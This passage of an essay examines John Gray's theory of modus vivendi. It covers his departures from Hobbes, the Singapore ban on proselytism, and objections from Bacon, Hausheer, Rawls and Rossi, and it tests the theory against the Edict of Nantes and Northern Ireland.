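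That condition shows how far Hobbes was from most liberals. Where toleration leads to fighting, he thought the sovereign should impose one form of worship. He gave subjects no right to free expression and preferred absolute monarchy.

Gray rejects Hobbes's belief that reason leads everyone to the same political conclusion. Hobbes derived the duty to obey from what any rational person would choose in order to escape a state of war, and he thought an undivided sovereign was the remedy everywhere. Gray thinks a federation may keep the peace in one country and an empire in another. He also takes from Machiavelli the view that any success in politics is partial and temporary and depends partly on luck. He expects people to renegotiate their settlements indefinitely, whereas Hobbes wanted a sovereign whose decisions would end disputes for good.

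Gray also refuses to put peace above everything else. In *Two Faces of Liberalism*, he says that when peace and justice conflict, neither always comes first. Hobbes could not have said this, because he held that there is no justice until a sovereign has established peace.

### Singapore

Singapore is Gray's best-known example of a non-liberal modus vivendi. He says people there have "full freedom of religious practice and belief, but proselytism is forbidden" (quoted in The New York Review of Books). He suggests that Singapore has avoided religious strife better than some liberal countries, perhaps partly for this reason.

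This misstates the law. Singapore's constitution protects the right to propagate a religion as well as to practise it. The government does restrict preaching that it thinks will cause hostility between religions, and under a 1990 act it can order a preacher to stop. Worship is not wholly free either. The government has banned the Jehovah's Witnesses' organisation since 1972, largely because its members refuse military service. But a state could have the rule Gray describes, which is enough for his argument.

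A liberal who believes in a universal regime would object to the rule even if it worked. Preaching is a form of speech, and many Christians and Muslims think their faith requires it. Bacon notes that such believers could call the ban discrimination, because it denies them a central part of their religion but has little effect on other religions. People who might have wanted to change their faith also lose the chance to hear about another one.

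A liberal who wants only peaceful coexistence would ask what the ban achieves. Singapore has reason to fear religious conflict. In 1950, eighteen people died in riots after a colonial court took a Dutch girl from her Muslim foster mother and returned her to her Catholic parents. But Singapore's later calm may owe more to prosperity, strict policing and the quotas that stop ethnic groups from clustering in separate public housing blocks. If those are enough to keep the peace, the ban restricts people needlessly. It might also endanger the peace if missionaries preached in secret and came to see the state as their enemy.

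This second liberal has no objection in principle, and would accept the ban if there were good evidence that it prevented riots. Many liberals will think she has given up too much. The New York Review of Books distinguishes her tolerance from liberal toleration, which treats free expression as a human right, and questions in what sense Gray's view is liberal. The London Review of Books (2001) similarly judges his position too extreme for most liberals to accept him as a liberal.

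### Why should peace guide politics?

If peace is one value among many, a society could apparently rank it below honour or salvation. Gray answers, in a passage Bacon quotes, that "all or nearly all ways of life" have some interest that peace would serve, so his case does not depend on ranking peace above other values. A monk who needs quiet and a trader who needs safe roads can both support a truce, much as people with very different plans can all want money.

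This answer explains well why people who disagree about nearly everything might still agree to avoid war, and it doesn't ask them to value peace for its own sake. But a community may want peace for its usefulness and still prefer to fight if the terms require it to give up its language or its holy city. Gray accepts this. He says that modus vivendi aims to reconcile conflicting goods, and that even peace is not a supreme good. He gives no general answer about how much justice a negotiator should give up for a ceasefire.

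Some groups do not want peace. In *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, a review of the book, Hausheer imagines belonging to a warrior class that would rather dominate others, or go down fighting, than coexist with them. Gray allows for such people with the words "nearly all". He can say that their neighbours have every reason to defend themselves, but he can give the warriors no reason to coexist unless they are likely to lose and would mind losing.

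Hausheer thinks this exposes Gray to his own criticism of Rawls, who calls people unreasonable if they will not accept fair terms. The objection is partly right, since both theories leave some people out, but Gray's leaves out fewer. A believer who wants a state church but will not fight for one can join a modus vivendi, though Rawls would probably call her unreasonable.

Hausheer's other point is more troublesome, because it applies to ordinary groups as well as warriors. People who want peaceful coexistence may disagree about what it allows. A missionary knocking on doors thinks she is coexisting peacefully, but the family inside may think she is intruding. Both want peace, so their shared interest in it cannot settle whether the state should stop her. They therefore have to bargain, and the stronger party is likely to get more of what it wants.

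### Does a modus vivendi last?

Rawls made this dependence on power his main objection. He uses "mere modus vivendi" for an arrangement that rests on interests alone, and his example is the relation between Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe. Each side believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Each might tolerate the other while too weak to win, but would have reason to stop once it became dominant.

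French history supports him. In 1598, after decades of religious war, the Edict of Nantes gave Protestants limited rights to worship, and accompanying grants let them keep garrisons in some fortified towns. The crown captured their main stronghold, La Rochelle, in 1628 and soon took away their remaining military privileges. In 1685 Louis XIV, who no longer had to fear the Protestants, revoked the edict.

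Defenders of modus vivendi reply that people's motives can change while they live under an agreement. Bacon reports John Horton's suggestion that a successful modus vivendi may be more stable than its critics allow, because citizens come to support the institutions that produced it. Rossi quotes Horton's observation that people who agreed to something reluctantly and under pressure often still think themselves bound by it. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls himself describes how citizens might at first accept liberal principles as a way to end a civil war and gradually come to believe in them.

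Northern Ireland is a better test than France because the balance between the two sides shifted while their agreement was in force. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 gave unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland, a joint government that neither can run alone. Unionists were then clearly the larger group. By the 2021 census, more people came from Catholic than from Protestant backgrounds, and in 2022 Sinn Féin, a nationalist party, won the most seats in the assembly. The main unionist party refused to share power for almost two years, but it returned in 2024, and war did not resume.

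This only partly supports Horton. Neither community has become strong enough to do without the other, so Rawls's prediction has not been fully tested. The agreement also guarantees human rights and equal treatment, and some people may keep to it because they think it is fair. If so, it has become more than a modus vivendi in Rawls's sense. Gray can accept this, because he counts any terms of peaceful coexistence as a modus vivendi, whatever people's motives for accepting them.

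Rawls's objection therefore shows that an agreement is fragile if people only ever value it for their own advantage. It is a weaker objection to making such an agreement, because people who have just stopped killing one another seldom share a conception of justice that they could rely on instead.

### Does Gray keep the universalism he rejects?

Bacon argues that Gray never really left the Enlightenment project. One reason is that the universal minimum sets limits for every government. The other, newer reason is that modus vivendi requires believers to change how they see their own religion. Gray says that conflicts between religious fundamentalists rest on errors, and that "internalising the truth of value pluralism" would dissolve them. But people who have internalised it no longer believe that their religion is the one right way for everyone. Bacon says this would transform them as thoroughly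 as the Enlightenment hoped to.

Horton had raised a similar worry, and Gray replied that a way of life can be worthwhile even if it rests on an illusion. Bacon answers that people may well live happily under an illusion, but not knowingly. An anthropologist can think that a ritual rests on a mistake and still see that it enriches the worshippers' lives, but the worshippers could hardly carry on as before if they thought it rested on a mistake.

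Bacon is right about this, and Gray's statements on it are hard to reconcile. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* he says modus vivendi does not aim to convert the world to value-pluralism. In a 2007 reply to his critics, he says modus vivendi "cannot be decoupled from value pluralism". Rodríguez-Fontenla traces the ambiguity to Gray's use of pluralism both to describe societies and to recommend how they should respond to conflict.

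Gray would do better to separate value-pluralism from modus vivendi, as Hobbes recommended peace without being a value-pluralist. Gray can believe that values are plural and that this explains why conflicts never end, while a Catholic and a Muslim accept the same truce without sharing this belief, because they are tired of fighting.

Bacon attributes all this to a fear of relativism that he thinks Gray needn't have. In his view, Gray could simply say that we have our reasons for our values and others have theirs, and keep to a plain Hobbesian modus vivendi. Bacon goes too far, though, when he treats the claim that nearly all ways of life have an interest in peace as a disguised appeal to a universal value. Nearly everyone needs clean water, and pointing this out doesn't amount to proposing a transcendent value. Gray's fear of relativism also seems reasonable. A plain modus vivendi could include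 a truce between two armed groups that leaves a third group enslaved, and Gray wants to say that this is wrong whatever the armed groups think. To say so, he has to be a universalist about some evils, but he can condemn slavery without prescribing one regime for everyone, which is what he objected to.

Cockram (2021), in *A counter-enlightenment of the present*, tries to save Gray's position without relying on the universal minimum. He accepts Matt Sleat's objection that any list of human rights is itself a product of politics, so it cannot serve as a politically neutral test. Instead he borrows Horton's view that a regime is legitimate if the people subject to it find it acceptable, for whatever reason. Cockram expects this to rule out the worst regimes, because people do not accept intolerable treatment.

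But people sometimes accept laws that harm them, particularly if their rulers control what they learn. A woman who has been taught since childhood that her husband may beat her might call the law that permits it acceptable. Bernard Williams, who also wanted to judge regimes by whether their subjects could accept them, held that acceptance does not count if the regime's own power produced it. The restriction is sensible, but anyone who applies it has to judge what people would believe if nobody had manipulated them. Gray's claim that being beaten is bad for anybody is simpler and more secure.

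### Gray as a political realist

Rossi reads Gray as a political realist. Realists in this sense, such as Williams and Raymond Geuss, think political theory should not work out moral principles independently of politics and then apply them to governments. On this reading, modus vivendi is mainly a way to justify institutions and gives little guidance on how to design them. A liberal country could keep almost all its laws and change only how it justifies them. For instance, it would defend free speech as the best deal its citizens have managed to reach, rather than as something that follows from the value of autonomy.

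Rossi thinks modus vivendi handles moral disagreement better than the usual defences of liberalism do, because it does not require people to accept a controversial ranking of values. But any regime that keeps the peace and protects basic interests meets its standard, so liberal regimes rank no higher than many others. If a movement wanted to replace a liberal government with an illiberal one that also met the standard, modus vivendi would give liberals no ground for objecting.

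Modus vivendi may give liberals slightly more support than Rossi suggests. Replacing a working government is dangerous, so a theory that values peace gives people a reason to keep the settlement they have. Liberals can also defend their institutions because they are attached to them, as Gray said in 1995. But the argument from peace would protect an established theocracy just as well, and liberals' attachment to their institutions gives no reason to citizens who do not share it. Rossi seems right that modus vivendi can justify a liberal state but cannot show that it is better than every alternative, though Gray would not regard this as a criticism.

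### Gray's present view

In his later books, Gray writes less about settlements and more about the illusions that he thinks prevent them. In *The New Leviathans: Thoughts After Liberalism* (2023), he returns to Hobbes, whom he calls a liberal and perhaps the only one still worth reading. Hobbes's state had only to protect its subjects from one another and from foreign enemies. Gray thinks today's states, in the West as well as in Russia and China, increasingly try to give people's lives meaning too. He believes the liberal civilisation that rested on tolerance is already gone.

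Gray also stresses that people will kill and die for ideas, and that Hobbes put too much trust in the fear of death. This fits the wars of religion well enough, but it weakens Gray's answer about peace. The more often people prefer a cause to their safety, the less a negotiator can rely on "nearly all" of them wanting a truce.

Part of the theory has survived almost unchanged. Noema's *What Comes After Liberalism* quotes Gray's recent view that the rule of law is "itself a political achievement", and will be insecure or contested unless a political settlement supports it. The article applies this to Donald Trump's trials and to American court battles over guns and abortion. Gray had already argued in *Enlightenment's Wake* that a legal order can help communities live together only if it rests on a successful settlement between them.

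Gray still holds the political half of modus vivendi, the belief that law depends on bargains which no theory can replace. It is less clear whether he still holds value-pluralism. He insisted on it in 2007 and does not seem to have withdrawn it, but his recent argument about the rule of law does not depend on it, since a monist could also think that courts are powerless without a political settlement. He is certainly less hopeful than he was in 2000, when he thought liberal societies had inherited a practice of toleration and needed only to adapt it to a more varied world. He now thinks they have largely lost that practice, and he offers no plan for restoring it.
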